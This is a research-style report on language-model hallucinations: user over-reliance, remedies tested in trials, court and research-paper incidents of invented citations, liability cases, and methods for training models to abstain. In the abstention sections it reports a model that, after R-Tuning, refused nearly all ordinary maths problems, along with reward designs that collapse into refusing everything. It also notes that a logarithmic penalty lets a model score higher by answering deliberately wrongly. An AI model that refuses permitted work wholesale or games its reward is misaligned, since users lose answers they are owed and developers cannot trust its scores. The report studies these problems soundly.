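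In *The valley of medium reliability* (2018), Cook argues that as AI failures become less frequent, they become stranger and people rely on the system more. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, and strangeness can help users notice errors. A stop sign mistaken for a frog, one of his examples, is much easier to notice than a slightly wrong tax threshold.

### Whether users learn to adjust

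Some evidence suggests that people are too critical of machines. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people stopped using simple algorithms after seeing even minor mistakes, and judged them more harshly than they judged human advisers. If users react this way to chatbots, they may abandon an unreliable one before it does much harm.

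Anthis and colleagues ran an experiment with 577 US adults. Participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and saw it fail on one, three or five of them. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where each success would earn them 50 cents. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

So people did adjust their bids, though perhaps not by enough. Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the same rate could have bid up to 45 cents after seeing one failure and 25 cents after seeing five, a drop of 20 cents, but actual bids dropped by six cents. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, though, so they may have expected to do worse than the demonstration, or bid less because of the effort.

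The experiment provides little support for the idea that users learn where a system is weak. Failures on easy diagrams did not reduce bids significantly more than failures on hard ones. The experiment also measured whether people would use the tool, and people who use a tool less don't necessarily check it more carefully.

More importantly, participants saw every failure because they could compare the result with the intended diagram. Users can learn only from errors they notice, and a parent who believes the false claim about birth certificates may pay for a court application without ever discovering the mistake. Experience with people doesn't help much either. According to *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, an essay on Bruce Schneier's website, people tend to make errors at the edges of their knowledge, so others can guess where to expect them, but AI errors don't follow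 this pattern.

Long-term use of AI may make people worse at catching errors. The International AI Safety Report cites an observational study in which clinicians were about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of working with it.

Attitudes might matter more than experience. In Beck's study, participants who were sceptical of AI missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall than those who liked it. The researchers measured these attitudes a week or more before the task and didn't try to change them, so the result doesn't prove that making people more sceptical would help.

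### Which remedies changed behaviour

A randomised trial supports displaying confidence alongside a model's answers. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi and colleagues gave 72 trained doctors six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy score and a traffic light based on the average of three language models from different families. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

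In the team's earlier trial, planted errors lowered the same kind of score by 14 points, so the display may have recovered about half of the loss. The comparison is rough because the two trials used different doctors and different versions of ChatGPT. The later trial also can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light.

The traffic light may work less well outside a trial. Other models can probably detect many errors that a researcher has planted in ChatGPT's answer, but models often share the errors they make on their own. If all three models made the same error, the light would be green, and the doctor would have even less reason to check.

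People also rely less on wrong advice if they have to make their own decision before they see the AI's, according to research cited in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). This suits a radiologist, who can read the scan first, but not someone who asks a chatbot about a benefit rule they don't know. Deciding first also takes away much of the time saved by using AI, which the International AI Safety Report identifies as a general difficulty with making people work without AI.

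*Trusting the Tool* cites some studies in which explanations increased over-reliance, and others in which they reduced it because checking the output was easy compared with doing the task alone. Links to sources probably also help only when checking is easy. A link that opens at the relevant sentence makes checking quick, while a link to a long document leaves the reader to find the passage. A link can also make an answer look trustworthy to people who never open it, even when the linked page doesn't support the answer, as with many of Google's AI Overviews.

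Some developers and researchers have tried highlighting the words or lines of code that a model is most uncertain about. Anthis and colleagues mention this work but consider it unsettled what drives reliance on generative AI. Highlights could help readers spend their limited time on the riskiest claims. But people using automated aids tend to overlook problems the aid doesn't flag, so highlights may also lead them to read the unmarked passages less carefully.

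The case for a standard disclaimer, such as a line under every answer warning that AI can make mistakes, looks weakest. The same words appear under true and false answers, so they don't help the user decide which answers to check. The doctors in the 2025 trial had 20 hours of training, and planted errors still lowered their scores considerably. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it is unclear how much the training helped, but a one-line notice is unlikely to help more.

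The International AI Safety Report mentions "reliance drills", which test whether employees rely too heavily on AI. A company could run one by planting known errors in AI output and counting how many its staff miss. For a realistic result, the planted errors should be about as rare as the system's own. If the system errs in 1% of answers, staff would need to check roughly 10,000 answers to encounter 100 planted errors.

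## Recorded incidents in law, research, business and public services

Courts keep the best records of people relying on false statements from language models. A legal brief cites earlier rulings to support its arguments, and anyone with access to a legal database can check whether those rulings exist. Opposing lawyers have a strong reason to check. If they find a false citation, the judge often addresses it in a written decision that the public can read.

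### Court filings

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, collects these decisions from around the world in a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. He includes a decision if the court found or implied that someone had relied on material that AI invented, usually a citation to a ruling that doesn't exist. An opponent's accusation isn't enough, although he makes exceptions for some decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. He doesn't try to track false citations with other causes.

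The number of cases in the database has tripled in less than a year. It was 712 in December 2025, according to Ochsner in *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, and 1,455 on 17 May 2026. By 19 October it had reached 2,203, including 1,264 from 2026, as Demir (2026) reports in *Commit or Abstain?*. The database grew by about five cases a day both from December to May and from May to October, close to the five or six a day that Ochsner reported in December.

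The number of US cases involving lawyers rose sharply in 2025. Vaquill, a legal data company, used a copy of the database from October 2026 and counted four such cases from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from roughly the first nine months of 2026. People who represented themselves accounted for 885 US cases, compared with 587 for lawyers. Self-represented litigants usually can't search commercial legal databases and often don't know that AI can invent cases, according to court rulings cited in *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026).

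About two-thirds of the cases come from the United States. In June 2026, the US had 1,116 of about 1,600 cases from 35 countries, while Canada had 173, Australia 74 and Britain 59, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). National counts differ because they use different counting rules. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 British cases in October by including suspected ones. Zheng (2026) found 111 Canadian decisions between January 2024 and March 2026 that flagged a total of 211 nonexistent cases.

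The best-known early case is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a personal injury claim against an airline in a New York federal court. The claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT to look for rulings they could cite against dismissal of the claim. ChatGPT invented at least six rulings, with quotations, and the lawyers didn't look them up. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the rulings, the claimant's lawyers stood by them and filed supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also made up. Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also ordered the lawyers to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake ruling.

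The client fared much worse in *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a leading case of 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) describes how the defence lawyer in this trademark dispute filed a brief citing 60 cases, 14 of which didn't exist. By his own account, he had found the cases through an internet search, put the brief through three rounds of AI review and never checked the citations himself. When Judge Failla ordered him to explain, his response contained another false citation, and he then filed a further brief with yet another invented case. In February 2026, the judge entered a default judgment, so his client lost the case without a decision on its merits. In October, she made the lawyer personally responsible for $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

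Asking a model to check its own work failed in Louisiana too. A law clerk found fabricated quotations in a lawyer's draft, so the lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that either did not appear in the cited rulings or misrepresented them. He fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course, but granted part of the lawyer's motion. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers still win because they were right on the merits.

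These penalties are fairly typical in size. Vaquill found a dollar figure in 158 of the 587 US cases involving lawyers, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of about $110,000, though the figures mix fines with the other side's legal fees. Courts imposed a professional sanction in 116 cases, and some entries record only a warning. The size of a fine is a poor measure of the harm the false citation did, because judges also punish what a lawyer does after someone finds the error. In two appeals in 2026, judges wrote that more candour would or might have led to lighter sanctions.

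Some courts have imposed heavier penalties. In November 2026, the European Court of Human Rights banned a Romanian lawyer over a submission full of inaccuracies and citation mistakes (So, 2026, *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use*). The same month, Ohio's Supreme Court suspended a lawyer indefinitely, partly for neglecting her clients and partly for AI-drafted filings.

Most decisions don't identify the AI product. In Vaquill's count, 117 of the 587 entries named one, and about half of those mentioned ChatGPT or another GPT model. ChatGPT's large share is weak evidence about its accuracy, because it is also the chatbot most people use. About 30 to 40 entries named a product made for lawyers, such as Westlaw's CoCounsel. These products search a legal database before answering, but Demir cites a study in which they still hallucinated on 17–33% of queries. The same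 research group had found a rate of at least 58% for general-purpose models in a separate study.

### Invented references in research papers

A work cited in a research paper also either exists or doesn't. Researchers can check every paper in a collection, including those nobody has complained about, so they can calculate how common nonexistent references are. They usually can't find out whether the authors used a model or what they asked it.

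Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found at least one invented reference in 295 of 17,842 papers from three leading conferences on language processing. Their program extracted about 742,000 references, picked out those that mentioned the conferences or the preprint site arXiv, and searched for their titles in several databases. It found no match for 4,104 references in 2,950 papers. The researchers then searched for these by hand and confirmed an invented reference in 10% of the flagged papers. Many of the false alarms came from the program misreading a title. The share of papers with an invented reference rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025, and the true share could be higher because the search didn't cover every reference.

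Expert reviewers regularly miss invented references. GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, scanned 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a major AI conference. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that the company found 100 invented references in 53 of the papers, each of which had passed three to five reviewers. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 17 invented references at the field's main US conference in 2026, up from three the year before.

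The largest audit of individual papers, by Maxim Topaz and colleagues at Columbia University, appeared in *The Lancet* in May 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the method. A program took references from 2.5 million biomedical papers, looked up each reference's identifier and compared the title on record with the title cited in the paper. If the two didn't match, it searched four databases for the cited title. Of 97.1 million references, it classified 4,046 as fabricated, and about 91% of such classifications were correct.

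| Papers checked | Share with an invented reference, earlier | Share with an invented reference, later |
|---|---|---|
| Language-processing conferences (Sakai and colleagues) | 0.28% (2024) | 2.59% (2025) |
| NeurIPS (*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*) | not measured | 1.1% (2025) |
| Biomedical papers (CIDRAP) | 0.04% (2023) | 0.36% (early 2026) |

These audits found few invented references in most of the affected papers. Of the 2,810 biomedical papers, 91% had one or two. At the other extreme, 60% of the 30 references that the program could check in a 2025 paper on a type of urinary surgery were made up. The fabricated titles matched the paper's narrow subject and named real urologists as authors. Topaz warns that invented evidence could reach patients through clinical guidelines, but the audit didn't trace any harm to a patient.

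Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a much higher estimate in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. They examined 111 million references from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host papers before journal review, and from PubMed Central, which collects published biomedical articles. They searched for each title in academic databases and then in Google Scholar. Such searches always miss some real publications, so they measured the share of missing titles before language models became popular and counted only the excess above it. By August 2025, the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. If the trend lasted until December, the four collections gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

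The *Lancet* audit also used PubMed Central, and the two results are hard to reconcile. Topaz's team found 4,046 fabricated references in just over three years of papers, while Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 for August 2025 alone. Zhao's rate per reference is about 20 times Topaz's rate for the end of 2025.

Both methods could be inaccurate. The *Lancet* audit could check only references with an identifier, such as a PubMed number, so it may have missed invented papers that lacked one. Zhao and colleagues assume that the share of real titles missing from the databases has stayed the same since 2022. If authors now cite more blog posts, software or very recent preprints, some of the excess isn't hallucination. They consider their figure a lower bound because they accepted any real title, even if the other details were wrong. But Sakai and colleagues cleared 90% of the papers their program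 had flagged, so estimates based on missing titles may be too high. The true number for PubMed Central probably lies between the two estimates.

Zhao and colleagues also estimate that 79% of nonexistent references submitted to arXiv pass its moderators, who don't routinely check reference lists. They then followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints into journals and found that 85% of the suspected fabricated references remained after peer review and editing. Topaz told ThePrint (2026) that 98.4% of the published papers his team had flagged had not been corrected.

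### Business, health care and public services

Outside courts and journals, nobody has a comparable series of incidents, and what is known comes from individual cases.

In 2025, an Australian government department paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 to review a computer system that penalises jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. The published report cited academic works that don't exist and contained a made-up quotation from a Federal Court judgment. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed the errors after Deloitte and the department had missed them, partly because the report attributed a nonexistent book to a law professor whose field he knew. Deloitte refunded the final instalment of its fee and issued a corrected version, which disclosed that the team had used GPT-4o. Deloitte didn't say whether the model had produced the false references. The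 department said the recommendations still stood.

Three doctors reported the health case in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases* (2025). A 60-year-old man wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, but not a doctor, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide, which is toxic in large amounts. Three months later, he went to hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He developed psychiatric hallucinations and stayed for three weeks.

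This case is unusually well documented, but the evidence for a hallucination is incomplete because the doctors never saw the conversation and couldn't establish what answer the man got from ChatGPT. When they asked an older version what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that the context mattered, but no warning about the danger. Bromide can replace chloride in some uses, such as cleaning, so the man's original answer may have been correct for a use he didn't mean to ask about.

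In public services, West Midlands Police in England used Microsoft Copilot while gathering information about supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv, who were due to visit Birmingham in November 2025. The force's report mentioned trouble at an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. Nobody in the force caught the error before the report went to the local safety group, which barred the visiting fans. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, first told MPs that the false match had come from a Google search. In January 2026 he admitted that it came from Copilot, and he retired within days. The report contained other errors, so the group might have barred the fans even without this one.

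All three cases came to light through someone with unusual knowledge or authority. Rudge knew the literature, the doctors could test for bromide, and members of Parliament could demand answers. A small business that follows a wrong answer about tax is unlikely to attract that kind of attention.

### Who has been held responsible

The person who signs a court filing is responsible for it. Rule 11 of the US federal court rules treats a signature as a promise that the signer has made a reasonable inquiry, and it makes no exception for work drafted by AI. *AI Made It Up. The Lawyer Signed His Name* (Goble, 2026) describes a Delaware ruling in which the judge fined a senior lawyer $2,500 over invented quotations. The lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. The judge didn't penalise the firm, which had an AI policy, had trained more than 200 people and required an experienced lawyer to check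 AI output.

A firm can still have to pay for its lawyer's errors. In Massachusetts, a judge found errors in about half the citations in a lawyer's brief, removed him from the case and ordered his firm to pay the other side's fees. Clients can lose even more. In *Flycatcher*, the court entered a default judgment against a company that hadn't written the briefs. Such a client may have a claim against its lawyer but has to bring another lawsuit to recover anything.

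The leading ruling on chatbots that companies offer to the public is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days, although the airline didn't allow applications after travel. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and that the correct policy was elsewhere on its website. The tribunal rejected both arguments. It ruled that customers don't have to check one part of a company's website against another, and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

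The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the amount was small. It also doesn't establish that the chatbot, which Moffatt used in November 2022, ran on a language model. But the tribunal's reasoning doesn't depend on the technology, so it would apply equally to a support bot like Cursor's that invents a policy. Few customers will go to a tribunal over a sum like Moffatt's, and a company may find it cheaper to compensate those who complain than to prevent the errors.

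Developers have mostly avoided liability so far. *Walters v. OpenAI* was the first US defamation case over a language model's output to reach a judgment. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely stated that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist doubted the claim, checked it and didn't publish it. In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, finding that the company had warned users about errors, that Walters hadn't proved it was at fault and that he had suffered no damage. Because the journalist caught the error, the case is not an incident under the definition used here, despite two years of litigation.

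A developer would find it harder to defend a case in which readers believed the false statement. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google over an AI Overview stating that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River says customers cancelled contracts because of the overview. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta over false statements that its chatbot made about him, and Meta settled in August 2025. He then sued Google. That case and Wolf River's were still pending at the end of 2025.

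Courts elsewhere may be stricter. In September 2025, a court in Hamburg issued a preliminary injunction ordering xAI to stop its chatbot, Grok, from repeating a false claim about the campaign group Campact's funding. A claimant can get an injunction without proving financial loss, which is often the hardest part of such a case.

### Which errors get recorded

A false statement enters Charlotin's database only if someone notices it, a court writes about it, and Charlotin hears of the decision, partly through volunteers. Invented cases are the easiest to notice because a quick search turns up nothing. Noticing that a real case doesn't support the argument takes longer because someone has to read it. Demir reports this second kind of error in 933 of the 2,203 cases (42%). Courts probably miss a larger share of these errors than of invented cases.

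In most other uses of chatbots, no opposing lawyer checks the answers and no public file records the errors. If a chatbot gives someone the wrong deadline for a benefit claim, they may lose the money and never find out why. Even a very low rate of such harm would produce far more incidents than have been recorded. At an invented rate of one in a million, 1,200 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users would come to harm each week by relying on a false answer. Two weeks would then produce more incidents than Charlotin's database has accumulated since it began.

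Recorded incidents are good evidence that a kind of harm happens and of how it happens, but not of how common it is compared with other kinds. Law dominates the record partly because courts document errors well. Health may look safer than it is because conversations with chatbots are private and illness has many possible causes.

#### An attempt at a rate for court cases

If two-thirds of the decisions come from the US, American courts account for about 1,100 recorded hallucination cases a year at the 2026 pace. US federal district courts receive roughly 300,000 new civil cases a year, so the rate would be about 0.4% if every recorded case were among them. The actual recorded rate is lower because many of the decisions come from state courts, which handle millions of cases.

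This calculation leaves out errors that nobody noticed, and it divides by all lawsuits, including those in which nobody used AI. A lawyer needs to know the share of AI-assisted filings that contain a false citation, but nobody knows how many filings are AI-assisted. Research papers have a better denominator, but the number of references that came from models is still unknown. In experiments that Zhao and colleagues cite, between 20% and 91% of model-generated references were fabricated, depending on the model and the subject. In all four of their collections of actual papers, the share is below 2%. Either authors take few references from models or they remove most of the false ones, and we can't tell which from the published papers.

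#### Whether errors are growing or people are finding more

The number of recorded court cases is a product:

recorded cases = filings that use AI × share with an uncaught false citation × share of those that end up in the database

Suppose that 100,000 filings use AI, 2% of them contain an uncaught false citation, and 10% of those reach the database. That gives 200 recorded cases. If use then triples and the share that reaches the database doubles, there will be 1,200 recorded cases, even though AI-assisted filings are no more likely to contain a false citation than before. (All these values are invented.)

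Recorded US cases involving lawyers rose about 15-fold from 2024 to 2025. Better detection probably explains part of this increase, since lawyers' use of AI is unlikely to have grown that much in a year. After *Mata*, judges and opposing lawyers knew what to look for. More people also sent in cases because the database had become well known.

Detection can't explain the increase in nonexistent references in research papers nearly as well, because each audit applied one method to both older and newer papers. Zhao and colleagues found the steepest growth from mid-2024 onwards, and Topaz's team dates the rise among published biomedical papers to the same year. That is about when papers written with early chatbots would have started to pass journal review. Fields with more signs of AI-assisted writing also had more nonexistent references (a correlation of 0.44). Topaz's team notes that paper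 mills, which sell low-quality or fraudulent papers, and changes in which journals PubMed Central includes may have contributed too. Some authors may have copied an invented reference from another paper or from Google Scholar without using AI themselves.

Heavier use of language models seems to be the main cause of the increase in nonexistent citations in papers. Before 2023, authors who cite nonexistent work published less than their peers (62% less on arXiv), but they have since largely caught up. They now write a larger share of all papers, which raises the total number of nonexistent citations even if each paper is no worse than before. Something similar may be happening in court, since a complaint with more citations has more chances of including a false one. *The New Pro Se* (2026) studied complaints filed without a lawyer in US federal courts. Among complaints not written on a standard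 form, those flagged as AI-written had a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.0 before ChatGPT.

Newer models haven't become reliably better at citing cases, though there is little sign that they have become much worse. According to Demir, *Who Checks the Citations?* tested eight generations of ChatGPT models and found no consistent fall in invented legal citations. GPT-5.1 produced them more often than the best GPT-4o version from mid-2024. Without steady improvement in the models, the number of false citations grows almost in proportion to use, unless lawyers and researchers check more citations before filing or publishing.

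## Training and instructing models to abstain

Abstaining prevents false answers but also withholds some right ones, so a developer has to decide how sure a model must be before it answers. Kalai and colleagues propose setting this threshold with a scoring rule and telling the model the rule.

### How sure a model has to be

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns on average

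p − L × (1 − p)

Abstaining earns nothing, so the model should answer only when this average is above zero, which means

p > L/(1 + L)

| Penalty for a wrong answer (L) | Answer only if the chance of being right is above | Average score for an answer with an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −1.0 |

L is the number of right answers that one wrong answer cancels out. At L = 0, the usual scoring, every guess is worth making. A tester can create the same incentive to abstain without a penalty by giving partial credit for abstaining. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0.75 and a wrong answer nothing, a model should again answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

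Exams and statistics have long used penalties for wrong answers. With language models, the tester can now write the penalty into the question, and the model can adjust to it. The right penalty depends on what the answer is for. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but they include no numbers, so any penalty L above zero fits that ranking.

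### What happened when researchers stated the rule

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues gave the SimpleQA questions to four leading models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They compared each model's ordinary answers with its answers under a simple method for reducing hallucination. In this method, the model answers the question twice, independently, and then judges whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one. Otherwise, it abstains.

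The table shows results per 100 questions when the researchers didn't mention a scoring rule. The wrong-answer counts come from subtracting one published score from another, so they may be off by one because of rounding.

| Model | Right, ordinary | Right, with double answer | Wrong, ordinary | Wrong, with double answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 44 | 14 |
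| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 47 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 20 |

The method removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third of Claude's. Each model also lost between 3 and 13 right answers per 100. All of them would therefore score lower with the method on a leaderboard that counts only right answers, so a developer who cares about that leaderboard has a reason not to use the method.

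The researchers then added the scoring rule to each question, with L set to 0, 1, 3 or 9. The double-answer method now beat ordinary answers for all four models at every penalty. At L = 1, it raised Gemini's average score from 0.46 to 0.55 and Claude's from 0.14 to 0.17.

This result is slightly less impressive than it sounds. At L = 0 the question includes an instruction never to abstain, so the researchers changed the method to have the model choose the better of its two answers. The gain there of 1 or 2 points per 100 comes from the second attempt, not from abstaining. The original method also won at L = 1 when the researchers applied the penalty without telling the models about it (GPT-5 went from 0.05 to 0.28), so the penalty alone was enough to favour the method.

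Stating the rule improved the models' ordinary answers. At L = 1, GPT-5's score without the double answer rose from 0.05 to 0.18, and Grok's from 0.02 to 0.22. The models also abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but still far too rarely. At L = 3 and L = 9, all four unaided models scored below zero, so a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher. At L = 3, a negative score means that the model got fewer than 75% of the questions it attempted right.

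SimpleQA is unusually hard, so these scores don't mean that a chatbot should abstain in ordinary use. A model that answers every question and gets 5% wrong still averages 0.5 points per question at L = 9.

### Whether models follow the threshold

*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 leading models on school mathematics, medical exam questions and graduate-level science questions, telling them the penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged up to 100 points. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The models almost never abstained at any penalty, and as the penalty rose, their scores soon fell below what they would have scored by always abstaining.

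*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found the same on hard questions, and also asked the models how confident they were. Applying the threshold rule to their reported confidence could improve their scores on Humanity's Last Exam. The models seem to have had some usable information about their own uncertainty that they didn't use when deciding whether to answer.

A model that abstains often may still not be following the threshold it was given. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on 1,000 short factual questions. At a stated threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by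 less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it.

Moon then told the models the probability that a candidate answer was correct, so they didn't have to judge their own knowledge. They only had to compare two numbers, such as 70% and a threshold of 90%. The models scored 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means switching between abstaining and answering exactly at it.

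The four leading models in Kalai's experiment did better, since they abstained more at higher thresholds. But Moon cites a study in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of only 10%, so large models can also respond poorly to thresholds. I conclude that a developer who adds "say you don't know if you are less than 90% sure" to a chatbot's instructions will probably get more abstentions, but with no assurance that 90% of the remaining answers are right.

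### Rewarding abstention during training

The alternative is to build the penalty into post-training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at each training question, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. If the score is 1 for a right answer and −1 for everything else, "I don't know" scores no better than a made-up answer.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, changed only the score for an abstention, from −1 to 0. This is the L = 1 rule, so the model should learn to answer when it is more than 50% sure. They trained two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on questions from CRAG, a factual question set, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. The table gives the averages for Llama as percentages of all questions.

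| Training and setting | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, closed-book | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| Rewarded for accuracy only, closed-book | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
| Abstention scored 0, closed-book | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |
| Original model, with documents | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 |
| Rewarded for accuracy only, with documents | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 |
| Abstention scored 0, with documents | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 |

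With documents, training that scored abstentions 0 both lowered errors and raised accuracy compared with the original model. The fairer comparison is with a model trained the same way but rewarded only for accuracy. Compared with that model, the one trained with abstentions scored 0 gave 29 fewer wrong answers and 8 fewer right ones per 100 questions. In the closed-book setting, it gave 43 fewer wrong answers and 6 fewer right ones. Training for accuracy alone almost eliminated abstention, and in the closed-book setting the model gave more wrong answers than it had before training.

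Wei and colleagues also varied the score for abstaining. They scored a right answer 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention r, which sets the threshold for answering at (1 + r)/2. The results below are for CRAG with documents.

| Score for abstaining | Implied threshold | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

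Moving from the first row to the second prevents 7.5 wrong answers per 100 questions and loses about one right answer, a trade almost anyone would accept. Moving from the second row to the third prevents only 3.6 more wrong answers and loses 6.1 more right ones. This ratio is roughly what the theory predicts, because answers with a 50–75% chance of being right include between one and three right answers for every wrong one. The second step might still be worthwhile in a hospital, but not in a quiz app.

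Training can also teach a model to refuse indiscriminately. Wei and colleagues compared their method, TruthRL, with R-Tuning, an older approach that trains a model to reply "I don't know" to questions it can't answer. They trained Llama on CRAG with R-Tuning, then tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The original model solved 83% of the problems. After R-Tuning, it declined 91.3% and solved 2.4%. The model trained with TruthRL declined only 2.7% and solved 84.6%.

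Rewarding abstention can make a model abstain too often. TruthRL's training method scores each attempt relative to the other attempts at the same question. *KARL* (2026) points out that on a hard question, where every attempt is either wrong or an abstention, abstaining scores best however small its advantage over a wrong answer. Enough hard questions can push a model towards abstaining on everything. Once it does, all its attempts earn the same reward, so training has nothing left to reinforce. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses this collapse.

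Several papers therefore adjust the reward to the question. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains search agents. It estimates how often the model gets each question right, then gives less credit for abstaining on questions the model usually gets right. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead bases the adjustment on how much a model's attempts at a question agree. This method beat a fixed reward on only 17 of 31 datasets without lowering accuracy.

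The main weakness of this evidence is that it comes from small models. Llama 3.1 8B has far less factual knowledge than a leading commercial model, so it makes many more errors that abstention can remove. Larger models may also lose fewer right answers to abstention. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining cut wrong answers without severely hurting performance, particularly in the larger models it tested.

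### Training a model to report its confidence

A fixed reward gives a model one threshold for abstaining, but the same model may write both quiz questions and medical summaries, which call for different thresholds. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Wu, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance report that they tried to solve this by training a model with a different stated threshold each time, but the model learned to ignore the threshold and refused too often even when errors carried no penalty. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) claims that a single trained model does follow stated targets, so the problem may be solvable.

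Another option is to train the model to state a probability with each answer and have ordinary software withhold the answers below a threshold. Then changing the threshold requires no retraining. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) uses the reward

c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the confidence that the model states. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99. A wrong answer costs 0.81 at 90% confidence but only 0.09 at 30%. If the answer's true chance of being right is p, the average reward is

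p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals the probability that its answer is right, p, so overstating or understating confidence lowers the average reward. When q equals p, the average reward is p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

A logarithmic penalty would also reward a model for reporting its confidence honestly, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a model can then score higher by giving deliberately wrong answers. Under the logarithmic penalty, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right scores about −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence scores 0. Under the squared penalty, the honest answer averages 0.25.

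Wu and colleagues arrived at the same squared reward by averaging the threshold rule over all possible thresholds. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on mathematics problems and tested it on BeyondAIME, a harder mathematics set. They measured how much the option to abstain improved the ratio of right to wrong answers, averaged over thresholds. The gain was 0.806 on a logarithmic scale for Qwen3-4B and 0.207 for GPT-5. If the logarithm is natural, abstention multiplied the small model's ratio by 2.2 and GPT-5's by 1.2. They did not train the small model on factual questions, but its stated confidence on SimpleQA was about as well calibrated as that of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

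But it answered far fewer SimpleQA questions correctly than those models did. A ratio of right to wrong answers also doesn't show how many right answers the user loses, since a model can improve it by answering only the easiest questions. Good calibration doesn't by itself prevent false answers. Kalai and colleagues note that a model could answer every question wrongly, state 0% confidence each time and be perfectly calibrated. The system would still have to withhold those answers, or the user would have to pay attention to the stated confidence.

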